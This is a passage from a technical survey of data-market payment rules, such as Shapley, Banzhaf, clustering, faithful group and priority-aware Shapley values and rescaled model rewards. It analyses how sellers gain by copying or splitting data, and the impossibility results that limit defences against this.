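Burnat and Davidson tested clustering in their simulated market, where eight sellers each had 60 examples and the model was a logistic regression. The examples had 24 features and came from four classes. They estimated Shapley values from 256 orders in which the sellers could join. The table shows the manipulating seller's average payment over 50 runs, relative to its payment when honest. The last three columns use the Shapley value over clusters, each with different evidence for linking data.

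| Manipulation | Ordinary Shapley | Clusters by true ownership | Clusters by source records | Clusters by similarity above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates spread over extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| The same with slightly altered duplicates | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Pure split among three accounts | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

All three kinds of evidence removed the gain from duplicates. Under a flat fee per submitted example, duplicates would have multiplied the payment by 1.77, and the ordinary Shapley value was barely better at limiting this gain. The results were similar with six sellers instead of eight, and with classes that were easier or harder to tell apart.

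Pure splits remained profitable unless the market knew the true owners, because the accounts share no items that could link them. The clusters consist of whole accounts rather than single examples, so in the smaller tests an honest market with four sellers and 200 examples has four clusters. If one seller makes a pure split into three accounts, the number rises to six.

Copying did not pay, but the figure of 0.96 is slightly puzzling because the theorem predicts exactly 1 for exact duplicates and known owners. Burnat and Davidson attribute the difference to estimation noise. But the difference is about four standard errors, and pure splits gave exactly 1.00 under the same rule, so the duplicates may have had a small effect on the trained models.

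Clustering also works with other semivalues. With known owners, the Banzhaf value over clusters gave 0.87 for duplicates and 1.00 for pure splits.

### False merges

If the market links datasets too readily, it merges the data of unrelated sellers. Suppose shops A and B are on the same street, and the market mistakes their records for one dataset but keeps both sets of records in the cluster. The cluster is worth 8,000 dollars alone and adds 5,000 to C's data, so its Shapley value is 6,500. C gets the other 3,500, which is 500 more than before the merger. If A and B split the cluster's share equally, each gets 3,250.

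If A now opens a second account with the same records, it collects two thirds of the cluster's payment, or 4,333 dollars. It gains 1,083 dollars by copying, compared with 833 under the ordinary Shapley value, so the defence has made copying more profitable.

Burnat and Davidson measured this effect by adding random errors to the true clusters. The seller spread slightly altered duplicates over extra accounts, and the market divided each cluster equally. Without clustering, this manipulation multiplied the payment by 1.71.

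| Error rate | Only false links between sellers | Only missed links |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 1.43 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 1.89 | 1.02 |
| 40% | 2.46 | 1.13 |

False links do much more damage than missed ones. At a false-link rate of 20%, the market would do better without clustering. At 40%, nearly all the accounts have probably merged into one cluster, so equal division becomes a flat fee per account. That alone would multiply the payment by about 2.4.

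Dividing by distinct items instead of equally helps considerably. In a separate set of 20 runs with 20% false links, it reduced the figure from 1.80 to 1.38. But the simulation made it easy to establish who owned each item, and it drew errors independently, whereas real errors are likely to cluster around sellers with similar data.

A third theorem from Burnat and Davidson limits the harm to honest clusters. If the representatives change no coalition's value by more than $\Delta$, no cluster's payment changes by more than $2\Delta$. However, the theorem treats the merged sellers as a single player from the start, so it leaves out what A and B together lose from the merger itself, which is 500 dollars in the example.

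### Photographs and news articles

The similarity cut-off has to be high enough to avoid treating honest sellers' data as copies, but low enough to catch altered copies. Burnat and Davidson tested this with photographs from CIFAR-10 and articles from AG News, using existing neural networks to turn each item into a list of numbers. Four sellers had 50 examples each, and one of them spread altered copies over extra accounts. For photographs, cut-offs of 0.90 and above removed the gain from copying. For news, cut-offs of 0.90 and below removed it, while cut-offs of 0.95 and above left the seller with 1.78 times the honest payment.

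This reversal comes partly from how they simulated altered copies. They added random noise of the same absolute size to every number. Treated as vectors, the lists for photographs have a length of about 28, so an altered copy still has a similarity of 0.9998 to the original. The lists for news articles have a length of 1, so the noise is about 39% as long as the list and the similarity drops to about 0.92. Paraphrasing a real article or cropping a real photograph could change the similarity by quite different amounts.

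Cut-offs that are too low fail through chains of links. Each pair of sellers may have only a few similar items, but one link from A to B and another from B to C are enough to merge all three. Burnat and Davidson propose to simulate this before the market opens, and to use only cut-offs at which fewer than 10% of clusters would mix different owners. They chose the 10% limit with the help of film reviews from IMDB and then tested it on a new set of photographs, STL-10. The gains were:

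| Cut-off | Film reviews | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No clustering | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 2.02 | 2.00 |
| 0.70 | 1.38 | 1.95 |
| 0.75 | 1.20 | 1.70 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 1.92 | 1.00 |

The simulation predicted that cut-offs from 0.78 upwards would be safe for the new photographs, and the results fit that prediction. But copying these photographs brought no gain even without clustering, so the test shows only the cut-offs at which clustering stops doing harm. On CIFAR-10 the gain without clustering was also small, at 1.07. Each seller in the photograph tests held a different class of image, and a seller without close substitutes has little to gain from copying. The evidence that clustering prevents profitable copying of real data therefore comes from text.

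It is also uncertain whether this approach scales. In a market where most items are unique and each forms its own cluster, there are almost as many players as items. Even with clusters of whole accounts, a single run on news articles with eight sellers and 100 examples each took over two hours.

### Shell companies

A market can also remove the gain from splitting a fixed dataset across accounts without finding out who owns them. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* calls such splitting a shell company attack. Suppose one batch of data is worth 4, two are worth 6 and three are worth 7, regardless of who supplies them. Seller A has two batches and seller B has one. If each seller counts as one player, A receives 4.50 and B receives 2.50. If A registers each batch under a separate company, there are three identical players who receive 2.33 each, so A collects 4.67 in total.

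The paper proves that such a split pays on average when all the data comes from the same distribution and the expected performance $u(s)$ with $s$ examples satisfies

$$u(s+3)-3u(s+2)+3u(s+1)-u(s)>0.$$

With diminishing returns, this means each further example contributes less than the one before, but by a smaller drop each time. The contributions in the example are 4, 2 and 1, so the drops are 2 and then 1.

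The proposed payment to a seller is the sum of the Shapley values of their individual examples:

$$\text{FGSV}(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i.$$

Here every example in the market is a player, and $S$ is the set of examples the seller owns. A receives 4.67 whether it uses one company or two. The rule pays all sellers from the start what they would earn if everyone had split their data completely, so they have no reason to split.

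This is the only rule that satisfies versions of the four Shapley axioms for groups and a fifth axiom, faithfulness, which requires that a group's payment not depend on how the other data is grouped. The proof starts with every example in its own group, where the four axioms give each example its ordinary Shapley value. If we then combine only some examples into a group $S$, the others' payments stay the same by faithfulness, so by budget balance $S$ must receive the sum of its members' values. By faithfulness again, $S$ receives the same payment however the market groups the rest.

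The paper tests the rule on an image generator, Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned on 30 logos from each of four brands. Dividing Google's logos into groups of 20 and 10, and Sprite's likewise, substantially raised both brands' shares under the ordinary group rule. Both earned more than Vodafone for images generated from a request for a Vodafone logo. Under the faithful rule, the shares hardly changed. Because each sample took nearly 30 hours to compute, this was a single experiment with very few samples.

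Another test used records of 442 diabetes patients, grouped in seven ways by sex, age and body mass index. Under the ordinary rule, each of three age groups came out as the most valuable in at least one grouping, whereas the faithful rule always valued the youngest group most.

Faithfulness doesn't stop copying, because the theorem assumes the data is fixed. A seller can gain from copying without opening another account, since each repeated example counts as a new player. The paper calls this an open problem and suggests removing duplicates first.

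### Originals and derivatives

Some derived data deserves payment of its own. A rotated photograph or a synthetic image may improve the model, but part of its value comes from the original. In *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose averaging marginal contributions only over joining orders in which every original comes before the data derived from it. If B has copied A's dataset, A always joins first and receives the full payment for that data.

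The rule can also make less trusted data tend to join later. Each player $i$ has a weight $\lambda_i$, and the probability of a permitted order $\pi$ is

$$p(\pi)\;\propto\;\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\lambda_{\pi_t}\,|M_t|}{\sum_{k\in M_t}\lambda_k}.$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the player in position $t$, and $M_t$ is the set of players among the first $t$ that have no derivatives within those $t$. We can imagine filling the order from the last position to the first, with only members of $M_t$ eligible for position $t$. A larger weight makes a player more likely to come late. The factor $|M_t|$ makes all permitted orders equally likely when the weights are equal.

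In Lee and colleagues' rule, the odds of choosing one eligible player over another for a position equal the ratio of their weights, and all permitted orders are equally likely when the weights are equal. They prove that no other rule that builds up the order in this way has both properties. Their rule keeps budget balance, additivity and zero payment for zero contribution, but not symmetry.

They tested it on a market for handwritten digits (MNIST) with eight sellers of 100 images each. One seller owned original images and another sold altered versions of them, for instance rotated or blurred. Four sold synthetic images from generative models. A copier took half its images from the owner and half from the seller of altered versions, and a poisoner did the same but gave every image a wrong label. The market used a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the payments, in units of accuracy, were:

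| Seller | Ordinary Shapley | Order of derivation | Order and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 0.096 | 0.527 | 0.527 |
| Altered versions | 0.115 | 0.093 | 0.055 |
| Four synthetic sellers together | 0.495 | 0.206 | 0.241 |
| Copier | 0.085 | −0.003 | −0.006 |
| Poisoner | 0.018 | −0.014 | −0.009 |

Under the ordinary Shapley value, the owner earned less than the seller of altered versions and less than each of the four synthetic sellers, although all their data came from the owner's. Under the new rule, the owner's images always join first, so the owner receives exactly what those images are worth alone, and the others receive only what their data adds. A similar test on CIFAR-10 gave much the same result for the owner and the copier. In the last column, the researchers gave the copier and poisoner high weights because they knew which sellers these were.

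*Rethinking Data Value* tests a simpler rule that places whole groups in order of production. In 100 simulated markets, adding derivative data did not change the payment to the raw-data group. The rule guarantees this because that group always comes first. Derivatives that transformed the data usefully still earned something.

The order of derivation does not stop sellers from copying their own data, however. Suppose A and B independently hold identical data, and A adds a copy, A′, which the market correctly records as derived from A. There are three permitted orders: A, A′, B; A, B, A′; and B, A, A′. A's original comes first in two of them, so A receives 2/3, as under the ordinary Shapley value. Giving the copy a high weight would reduce A's share, to 50.8% if A′ has a weight of 32 and the others have a weight of 1. But a market that knows A′ is a copy could instead merge it with the original.

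The rule also depends on an accurate record of which data came from which. A copier who hides the source counts as an independent seller, and one who persuades the market that the original is the copy takes the whole payment. Lee and colleagues suggest changing one link in the record at a time to find which links matter most. They tested this on a model that predicts people's incomes, with its 12 input features as the players. Most single changes shifted the results by less than 5%, but a few had a much larger effect. A market should check those links first.

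Their later rule, in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, makes precedence a matter of degree. When the original weights are equal, the probability of an order is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\beta\sum_{i\ne j}\omega_{ij}\,\mathbf 1[j\text{ comes before }i]\Big),$$

where $\omega_{ij}$ is the strength of the case for putting $i$ before $j$, and $\beta$ sets how much such evidence counts. For two identical datasets with $\beta\omega=1$ in favour of one of them, that one receives 73% of the revenue, and with $\beta\omega=3$ it receives 95%. This suits a market with uncertain evidence about who copied whom, although the paper's application is to combinations of language models and not to data sellers.

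### Combining the three rules

The three rules deal with different manipulations, and Burnat and Davidson suggest ways to combine them. A market could first merge copies into clusters, then compute a Shapley value for each cluster and pay each owner the sum for their clusters, as the faithful rule does. If the clusters are small units such as single images, rather than whole accounts, a seller who divides them among shell companies receives the same total. The market then doesn't need to know that the companies have the same owner, provided that sellers can't cut the units into smaller pieces.

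With a trustworthy record of derivation, the market could also require original clusters to join before derived ones. Exact copies would then share a cluster with their original, while rotated or synthetic images would stay separate and earn the value they add. Lee and colleagues already combine two of the three ideas by valuing individual images in order of derivation and adding up the values for each seller. Nobody has tested all three together, and Burnat and Davidson's experiments don't include the priority-aware rule.

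The result would still depend on the evidence used in the first step. Suppose A and B independently hold the same data, and A submits a copy of its own under a second account. A similarity test puts all three accounts in one cluster, and dividing equally among them again gives A 2/3. Source records could link the copy to A and leave B in a separate cluster, so that each seller keeps half, but A can prevent this by submitting the copy without its source record.

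## Paying sellers with access to the trained model

When sellers A and B hold identical data and share a fixed sum of money, any money A gains by copying its data comes from B. But if both want the trained model instead of money, the market can give each of them the best version. If A opens a second account with the same data, the market gives that account a third copy of the model, which costs nothing to make and takes nothing from B.

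If every seller received the same model, they would have little reason to contribute more than the minimum. Sim and colleagues therefore give better models to sellers with more valuable data, using a rescaled Shapley value.

### Rescaling the Shapley value

Let $r_i$ be the value of the model that seller $i$ receives. Two conditions replace budget balance: no model is worth more than $v(N)$, and at least one seller receives a model worth exactly $v(N)$. The rewards of $n$ sellers can therefore add up to anything from $v(N)$ to $n\,v(N)$. If the market used Shapley values directly as rewards, the rewards would add up to only $v(N)$, and usually nobody would receive the best model.

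Let $\phi^*$ be the largest Shapley value among the sellers. The reward is

$$r_i=\Big(\frac{\phi_i}{\phi^*}\Big)^{\rho}\,v(N),$$

where the market chooses the exponent $\rho$ between 0 and 1.

Suppose the three shops want the forecasting model for themselves, and each point of accuracy is worth 1,000 dollars to each of them. Their Shapley values are 4, 3 and 3, and a model trained on all the data is worth 10. The rewards, in thousands of dollars, are:

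| Exponent | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 25 |
| 0.776 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 27.3 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

At $\rho=1$ the rewards are proportional to the Shapley values. Lowering $\rho$ improves the other shops' models without affecting A's, which is already the best possible. At $\rho=0$ every shop gets the best model.

### Fairness, participation and stability

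Sim and colleagues call a set of rewards fair if it meets four conditions:

- A seller whose data adds nothing to any coalition receives a worthless model.
- Two sellers who contribute equally to every coalition receive equally good models.
- If one seller contributes at least as much as another to every coalition, and more to some coalition, that seller receives a better model.
- If a seller's data becomes more valuable to some coalition and nothing else changes, the seller's model improves, unless it is already the best.

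The formula meets all four fairness conditions at any exponent above 0. An exponent of 0 produces the largest total benefit but is unfair, because it gives every seller the best model, even one whose data is worthless.

Sellers also need a reason to take part, so nobody should receive a worse model than they could train alone. Exact proportionality can break this condition. In an example from Sim and colleagues, two sellers' datasets are worth 7 and 5 alone and 8 together. Their Shapley values are 5 and 3, so at $\rho=1$ the second seller would receive a model worth only 4.8. Everyone does at least as well as alone if

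$$\rho\le\min_i\frac{\log\big(v(\{i\})/v(N)\big)}{\log\big(\phi_i/\phi^*\big)},$$

where the minimum leaves out sellers with the top Shapley value. In this example the limit is about 0.92. The problem arises with diminishing returns, because a seller's Shapley value is then at most what their data is worth alone.

The last condition is stability, which means that no group of sellers should be able to leave and train a model that is better than every member's current one. At $\rho=1$ all three shops do better than alone, but B and C each receive a model worth 7.5 and could together train one worth 8 without A. Sim and colleagues therefore require each seller's model to be at least as good as one trained on the data of everyone whose Shapley value is no higher than that seller's. For the shops, this means lowering the exponent $\rho$ to 0.776. The models' values are then less proportional to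 the sellers' Shapley values, and A has to accept that B and C get better models for the same data.

### Making a weaker model

To make a model worth exactly $r_i$, Sim and colleagues add random noise to the outcomes in everyone else's data, such as other hospitals' measurements of disease progression, and leave seller $i$'s own data unchanged. With no noise the model is worth $v(N)$, and with unlimited noise it is worth $v(\{i\})$. A search then finds the amount of noise that gives the required value. The method can't produce the model worth 4.8 in the example above, because the second seller's own data already gives a model worth 5. The market could instead train the model on part of the data, but there are exponentially many subsets to search, and perhaps none has the right value.

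A follow-up, *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024), reduces the weight of the pooled data in training instead of adding noise, which keeps the weaker models more similar to the best one.

Sim and colleagues measure value by information gain, which is the reduction in uncertainty about the model's parameters:

$$v(S)=H(\theta)-H(\theta\mid D_S).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $D_S$ is the coalition's data. The sellers don't need to agree on test data, which could be difficult if, for example, one hospital mainly treats women and another mainly young patients.

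In their first experiment, three sellers each had 250 artificial data points. One seller's data covered the full range of an input, and the other two sellers' data covered half each. Their Shapley values were 34.6, 29.2 and 30.8. With the exponent $\rho=1$, they would receive models worth 94.6, 80.0 and 84.2, which add up to 2.7 times $v(N)$. At every exponent, each seller received a model worth more than one trained on its own data alone, and predictions on test data improved as the exponent fell.

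The results were less consistent on real data about diabetes patients and Californian houses. The model a seller received usually predicted better than one trained on the seller's own data, but about 15% of the time it predicted worse. Some sellers with lower Shapley values received models that predicted better than the top seller's. Information gain can therefore rank models differently from the accuracy that sellers care about. In a test with ten sellers and $\rho=0.5$, most received models with almost the best possible accuracy, because a good model didn't need all the data.

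### Copying for a better model

Under this scheme, copying can leave a seller worse off. If shop A submits its records again under a second account, A's two accounts and B each have a Shapley value of 2.42, and C has 2.75. At $\rho=1$, C now gets the best model, and the others get models worth 8.8. The copy would have earned A an extra 833 dollars under money payments, but here it lowers the value of A's best model by 1,200 dollars.

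In general, if copies are redundant, adding data never makes a coalition worse and the exponent is fixed, none of the copier's accounts receives a better model than the copier did before copying. The proof uses a property of the Shapley value called balanced contributions, under which the amount one account loses when a second joins equals the amount the second loses because the first is there. So when the copy joins, each other account loses as much as the copy loses because of that account. No account reduces the copy's Shapley value more than the original does, because the copy adds nothing to a coalition that already contains the original. The original therefore loses at least as much as any other seller's account. Since its Shapley value was no higher than the top one to begin with, its ratio to the top value can't rise.

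There are three ways around this result. The first is to combine the models. If the market draws noise separately for each account, a seller with two equally noisy models can average their predictions and halve the variance that the noise adds. This could benefit the seller when many sellers hold similar data, because submitting a copy then hardly changes the quality of each model.

The second is to repeat data within one account. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that duplicates can increase information gain, because the model treats them as new evidence. Suppose sellers are estimating an average, and $m$ readings provide $\tfrac12\log_2(1+m)$ bits of information. A has 3 readings, worth 1 bit, and B has 15, worth 2 bits. A's Shapley value is 36% of B's, so A should receive a weaker model. But if A lists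 each reading five times, the two datasets look equally informative and A receives the best model.

Sellers could also share models after the market has distributed them. At $\rho=1$, shop A's model is worth 2,500 dollars more to B than the one B receives, so A could sell B a copy for any price below that. If B expects such an offer, it has less reason to contribute good data. A lower $\rho$ reduces the gain from resale but also weakens the reward for contributing. Sim and colleagues assume that participants are honest, so their analysis excludes resale.

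Copying can still harm a rival. Suppose A and B hold identical data worth 1, and C holds unrelated data worth 2. At $\rho=0.5$, A and B each receive a model worth 1.5. If A adds a copy of its data, A and B each receive a model worth only 1.2. Although models can be copied for free, the rule bases rewards on how sellers' Shapley values compare, and the copy lowers A's and B's values relative to C's.

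### Successors to the rescaled Shapley value

Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources*, restore the balanced contributions that rescaling destroys. They require any two sellers to gain equally from each other's participation:

$$r_i(N)-r_i(N\setminus\{j\})=r_j(N)-r_j(N\setminus\{i\}),$$

and the same within every smaller group. They prove that only one rule meets this condition while giving someone in each group the group's best model and leaving outsiders with what they can train alone.

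The market computes the rewards for pairs first, then for larger groups. For the shops, A and B as a pair would receive 8 and 7, A and C would receive 9 and 7, and B and C would receive 8 and 7. When all three join, A receives 10. B's participation raises A's reward from 9 to 10, so A's participation must raise B's reward by the same amount, from 8 to 9. C's participation raises A's reward from 8 to 10, so A's participation must raise C's reward from 7 to 9. With rewards of 10, 9 and 9, B and C no longer have a reason to leave. Copying is counterproductive here too, because if A adds a copy, its models fall to 9 and C's rises to 10.

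Under this rule, a newcomer can leave an existing participant with a worse model. In one of the paper's examples, a participant's reward falls from 7 to 5 when a fourth member joins, because the group now depends less on that participant.

Filter and colleagues' ratio-based rule keeps the rescaling but replaces each marginal contribution with a relative one, $v(S\cup\{i\})/v(S)-1$, which is set to zero if $S$ is worth nothing. In a simulation with seven participants, the weaker ones received better models than under the ordinary Shapley value. They argue that raising accuracy from 10% to 20% deserves more than raising it from 90% to 92%, but the ordinary Shapley value already gives more credit for the first improvement, because it is a gain of ten points rather than two.

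For the shops at $\rho=1$, the ratio-based rule gives 10, 5.9 and 6.9, so B gets slightly less than it could achieve alone. The formula also fails if all sellers hold identical data, because every relative contribution is zero. But the paper shows that Sim and colleagues' conditions allow more than one rule.

Sim, Fan and colleagues address the problem that duplicates inflate information gain. They value data by how well a model trained on it predicts test data that the sellers haven't seen. They prove that a seller maximises its expected Shapley value by submitting honestly if the others do too. This proof doesn't carry over to the rescaled rewards, because $\phi^*$ depends on what sellers submit. The market would have to fix the scale in advance and cap the rewards. In their test with a cap, a seller who submitted three copies of its data could earn the same maximum as an honest one. They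 also assume that each seller has only one account, which a market could check through business registrations.

*Paid with Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a different problem, which is that the market doesn't know what it costs each participant to contribute. Its contracts offer more accurate models in return for larger contributions.

### A market where everyone buys and sells

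Ohrimenko and colleagues describe a market in which everyone who supplies data also buys a model for their own task. The market divides the payments according to how useful each participant's data was.

Let $G(S)$ be the accuracy, on a shared task, of a model trained on the data of coalition $S$. Participant $i$ pays for an improvement of $a_i=G(N)-G(\{i\})$ and receives a share of the total. The market gets these shares from the Shapley value of a special value function:

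$$v(S)=G(S)+\sum_{j\in S}\big[G(S)-G(\{j\})\big].$$

The first term is the model's accuracy, and the sum is what its users gain from it. Take the two hospitals whose models are 40% accurate when trained on their own data and 90% accurate when trained on the combined data. Their joint value is $0.9+0.5+0.5=1.9$. If one hospital opens a second account with a copy of its data, the value rises to 2.4 because there is another buyer, even though the model is no better. The copier's share of the total Shapley value falls from 50% with one account to 46% with two, but its two accounts pay two thirds of the money collected.

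If $\psi$ is the copier's honest share, $\psi'$ is the share of each account after one copy, and $a$ is the total paid before copying, the copy doesn't pay as long as

$$2\psi'(a+a_i)\le\psi a+a_i.$$

Ohrimenko and colleagues prove that this holds for complementary data. In their two-party test with handwritten digits, the copier's combined share stayed equal to the honest party's under the special value function but rose under plain accuracy. The copier's revenue still grows with each extra account because that account also pays in, but the increase is only half of what the account pays.

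When returns to data diminish, a seller can earn more by copying its data. Suppose two hospitals independently hold the same data, which gives 90% accuracy, and a clinic has a model that is 40% accurate and data that can't improve on the hospitals' model. The hospitals need no improvement and pay nothing, while the clinic pays for a 50-point improvement. Each of the three receives a third of this payment, or 16.7 points. The clinic gets a share because the value function gives it credit for the improvement it buys. If one hospital adds a copy of its data under an extra account, its income rises to 22.0 points and the other hospital's falls to 11.0. The extra account pays nothing because it needs no improvement.

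In the version for several tasks, $G(S)$ becomes a sum over all distinct tasks. The proof assumes that a copy comes with the same task as the original, but a seller could give the copy a different task. Suppose one of the two hospitals with 40% accuracy opens a second account with the same data and a task that this data solves perfectly but the other hospital's data is useless for. The new account pays nothing, but the solved task adds to the value the hospital's data creates. By the formula, the hospital receives 64 of the 100 points collected and still pays 50. The market would need to reject tasks that nobody wants solved.

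### Customised models and resale

Before calculating payments, the market selects training data for each task. It uses an ordinary Shapley value based only on accuracy, and leaves out datasets that score below a threshold. It then trains each participant's model to do well on that participant's task and badly on everyone else's, by maximising

$$\text{accuracy on relevant data}-\lambda\times\text{total accuracy on other participants' tasks},$$

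where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This gives participants a reason to submit their real task, and makes the model less useful to anyone with a different one. Ohrimenko and colleagues tested this with ten participants, each of whom wanted to recognise two neighbouring digits. Each model worked well for its owner's digits, was mediocre for tasks that shared one of them and was useless for the rest.

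Customising a model doesn't prevent its resale to someone with the same task, such as another hospital that diagnoses the same disease. The clinic in the example pays 33.3 points after receiving its share of the revenue, so either hospital could undercut the market by selling it a model directly. Ohrimenko and colleagues also propose running the market on secure hardware, which would prevent the operator from copying the data or the models but wouldn't stop a participant from passing on a model after receiving it.

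## Whether all the revenue can be paid out

Payments in money have to add up to a fixed sum, whereas rewards in the form of trained models don't, because models can be copied. The Shapley value pays out all the revenue but rewards sellers for copying their data. The similarity discount, the Banzhaf value and the Robust Shapley value remove that reward but can leave revenue unpaid. Clustering can avoid both problems if the market knows who owns each account. Agarwal and colleagues prove that an anonymous market can't both pay out all the revenue and remove the reward for copying.

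### Three cases

Their proof compares three markets, each with one unit of revenue:

1. Sellers A and B hold identical data. If the market treats identical accounts equally and pays out everything, each seller receives 1/2.
2. A submits the same data again under a second account, so there are three identical accounts.
3. A doesn't copy, but a third honest seller, D, independently holds the same data. There are again three identical accounts, and equal treatment and full payout give each seller 1/3.

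An anonymous market can't distinguish the second case from the third. It must pay 1/3 per account in both, so in the second case A collects 2/3 instead of 1/2. To remove A's gain while still paying out everything, the market would have to give B at least 1/2. But it can't identify B's account, and in the third case the same payments would favour one honest seller over two others with identical data.

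The market must therefore give up equal treatment, full payout or robustness to copying. Allowing for a small estimation error doesn't help, because A gains 1/6 of the revenue by making one copy and almost 1/2 by making many.

Agarwal and colleagues leave open which robust rule comes closest to full payout. For identical data, the answer follows from the same comparison. Let $p_m$ be the share of revenue that each of $m$ identical accounts receives. If one of $n$ honest sellers adds a copy, that seller has two of $n+1$ accounts, so robustness requires $2p_{n+1}\le p_n$. A sole seller can receive at most the whole revenue, so $p_1\le 1$ and

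$$p_m\le\frac{1}{2^{m-1}},\qquad\text{so the total payout is at most}\quad\frac{m}{2^{m-1}}.$$

The Banzhaf value reaches this limit exactly. When all accounts hold identical data, the rules pay out these shares of revenue:

| Identical accounts | Banzhaf (the maximum) | Robust Shapley | Similarity discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
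| 4 | 50% | 33% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

If ten honest sellers hold identical data, no rule that treats them equally and always deters copying can pay them more than 2% of the revenue in total, unless the market's operator knows who they are.

### Earlier results on collusion

Game theorists have found similar conflicts in work unrelated to data. *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks* (van den Brink, 2012) shows that no rule meets three requirements at once: full payout, zero payment for players who contribute nothing, and collusion neutrality, which means that two players' combined payment doesn't change if they act as one. The Shapley value meets the first two requirements, and the Banzhaf value meets the last two.

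To see why, suppose sellers X, Y and Z each hold one part of a dataset that is worth 1 when complete and nothing otherwise. If Y lets X act for both of them, Y contributes nothing and receives nothing, so X must receive what X and Y received together before. If Y lets Z act for both instead, Z receives the combined payment and X's payment stays the same. But both agreements produce the same game, in which X and Z are needed and Y isn't. X must therefore receive the same amount in both cases, so Y's original payment must have been zero. The same argument applies to X and Z, so none of the revenue can be paid out.

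This argument doesn't assume equal treatment, so dropping that requirement wouldn't resolve the conflict with collusion neutrality. It would resolve the conflict over copying, since a market could then credit only the earliest submission of any dataset. Collusion neutrality is more demanding because it requires that sellers neither gain nor lose from any merger, including one between sellers of complementary data.

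Equal division of the revenue among all players combines full payout with collusion neutrality. Van den Brink (2009), in *Efficiency and Collusion Neutrality of Solutions for Cooperative TU-Games*, proves that it is the only symmetric rule to do so. But the result assumes a fixed set of players, in which a player who lets another act for both still collects a share. If sellers can open accounts freely, equal division pays every account the same amount, so copying is very profitable. Van den Brink's other way to get both properties is to let only connected players cooperate, in a network without loops. That hardly fits a data market, where a model can be trained on any combination of datasets.

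In *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, Knudsen and Østerdal (2005) prove that when the number of players can change, no rule that pays out all the revenue and ignores players' names can make both merging and splitting unprofitable in every market. Their proof uses an example with revenue of 6, where X's and Y's data are worth 1 each alone and 4 together, and Z's data always adds 2.

Suppose a rule prevents sellers from gaining by merging or splitting, so that neither changes their total payment. If X and Y merge, the market has two sellers with unrelated data worth 4 and 2. The same market would result if three sellers had unrelated data worth 2 each and two of them merged. Equal treatment would give those three sellers 2 each, so the merged pair must receive 4. X and Y must therefore have received 2 each before merging, and Z also receives 2.

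If Y and Z merge instead, their combined data is worth 3, X's is worth 1, and all of it together is worth 6. The same market could arise if three of four equal sellers merged, where the data of one, two, three or four of them is worth 1, 2, 3 or 6 respectively. Each of the four would receive 1.5, so the merged three would receive 4.5. Y and Z therefore also receive 4.5 after merging, which contradicts the assumption because they received only 4 before.

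Each protection is possible on its own. A market can make splitting unprofitable by paying all the revenue to the seller with the highest stand-alone value, and dividing it equally if there is a tie. Knudsen and Østerdal note that this works if combining two datasets never yields less than the sum of their separate values. Copies break that condition, because two copies of a dataset worth 1 are together still worth only 1, so the rule may still reward copying. For example, if A and B tie for the highest value and A adds a copy under another account, A holds two of the three top accounts and its share rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

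### What the accounts don't reveal

Burnat and Davidson qualify the impossibility. Equal treatment and robustness to copying are compatible in themselves. Burnat and Davidson regard the difficulty as a limit on what the market can find out, since two accounts with identical data look the same whether they have one owner or two. To turn this limit into a formal impossibility, they write, one would need a stronger assumption about what sellers are entitled to. Agarwal and colleagues' requirement of full payout has that effect.

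They illustrate the compatibility by dividing a single payment equally among all accounts with the same data, but this still rewards A for copying data that B also holds. The Banzhaf value is a better example. It treats identical accounts equally and removes A's gain, but it does not pay out all the revenue.

The market therefore needs outside evidence of ownership. Burnat and Davidson cite Douceur's 2002 argument that a distributed system needs a trusted authority or a scarce resource to stop people from creating multiple identities. A market could check sellers' identities, though records of where data came from can reduce their privacy.

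A fee per account would discourage sellers from opening extra accounts for copies. When all sellers hold identical data, the first copy raises the copier's Shapley payment by at most 1/6 of the revenue, and each later copy adds less. A fee of 1/6 of the revenue would remove the gain, but honest sellers would have to pay it too, and if there were six of them, it would equal each one's entire payment.

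### The rules side by side

Suppose A and B hold identical data worth 1, and C holds unrelated data also worth 1. The buyer pays 2, and still pays 2 after A adds one copy. The table shows payments before and after the copy. The similarity discount uses $\lambda=\log 2$, the Banzhaf payments are not rescaled, and both clustering rules use the Shapley value.

| Rule | A's total | B | C | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
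| Shapley | 0.50 → 0.67 | 0.50 → 0.33 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Similarity discount | 0.25 → 0.17 | 0.25 → 0.08 | 1 → 1 | 0.50 → 0.75 |
| Banzhaf | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.25 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0.25 |
| Robust Shapley | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.33 → 0.17 | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.50 → 0.67 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Clusters, divided by account | 0.50 → 0.67 | 0.50 → 0.33 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Clusters, divided by owner | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 |

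Of the rules here, only division by owner pays out all the revenue, removes A's gain and protects B. If the extra account belonged to an honest seller, D, division by owner would instead pay A, B and D 1/3 each. The other rules would pay each account the same as they do after A's copy, so the Banzhaf value would pay the three honest sellers 0.25 each.

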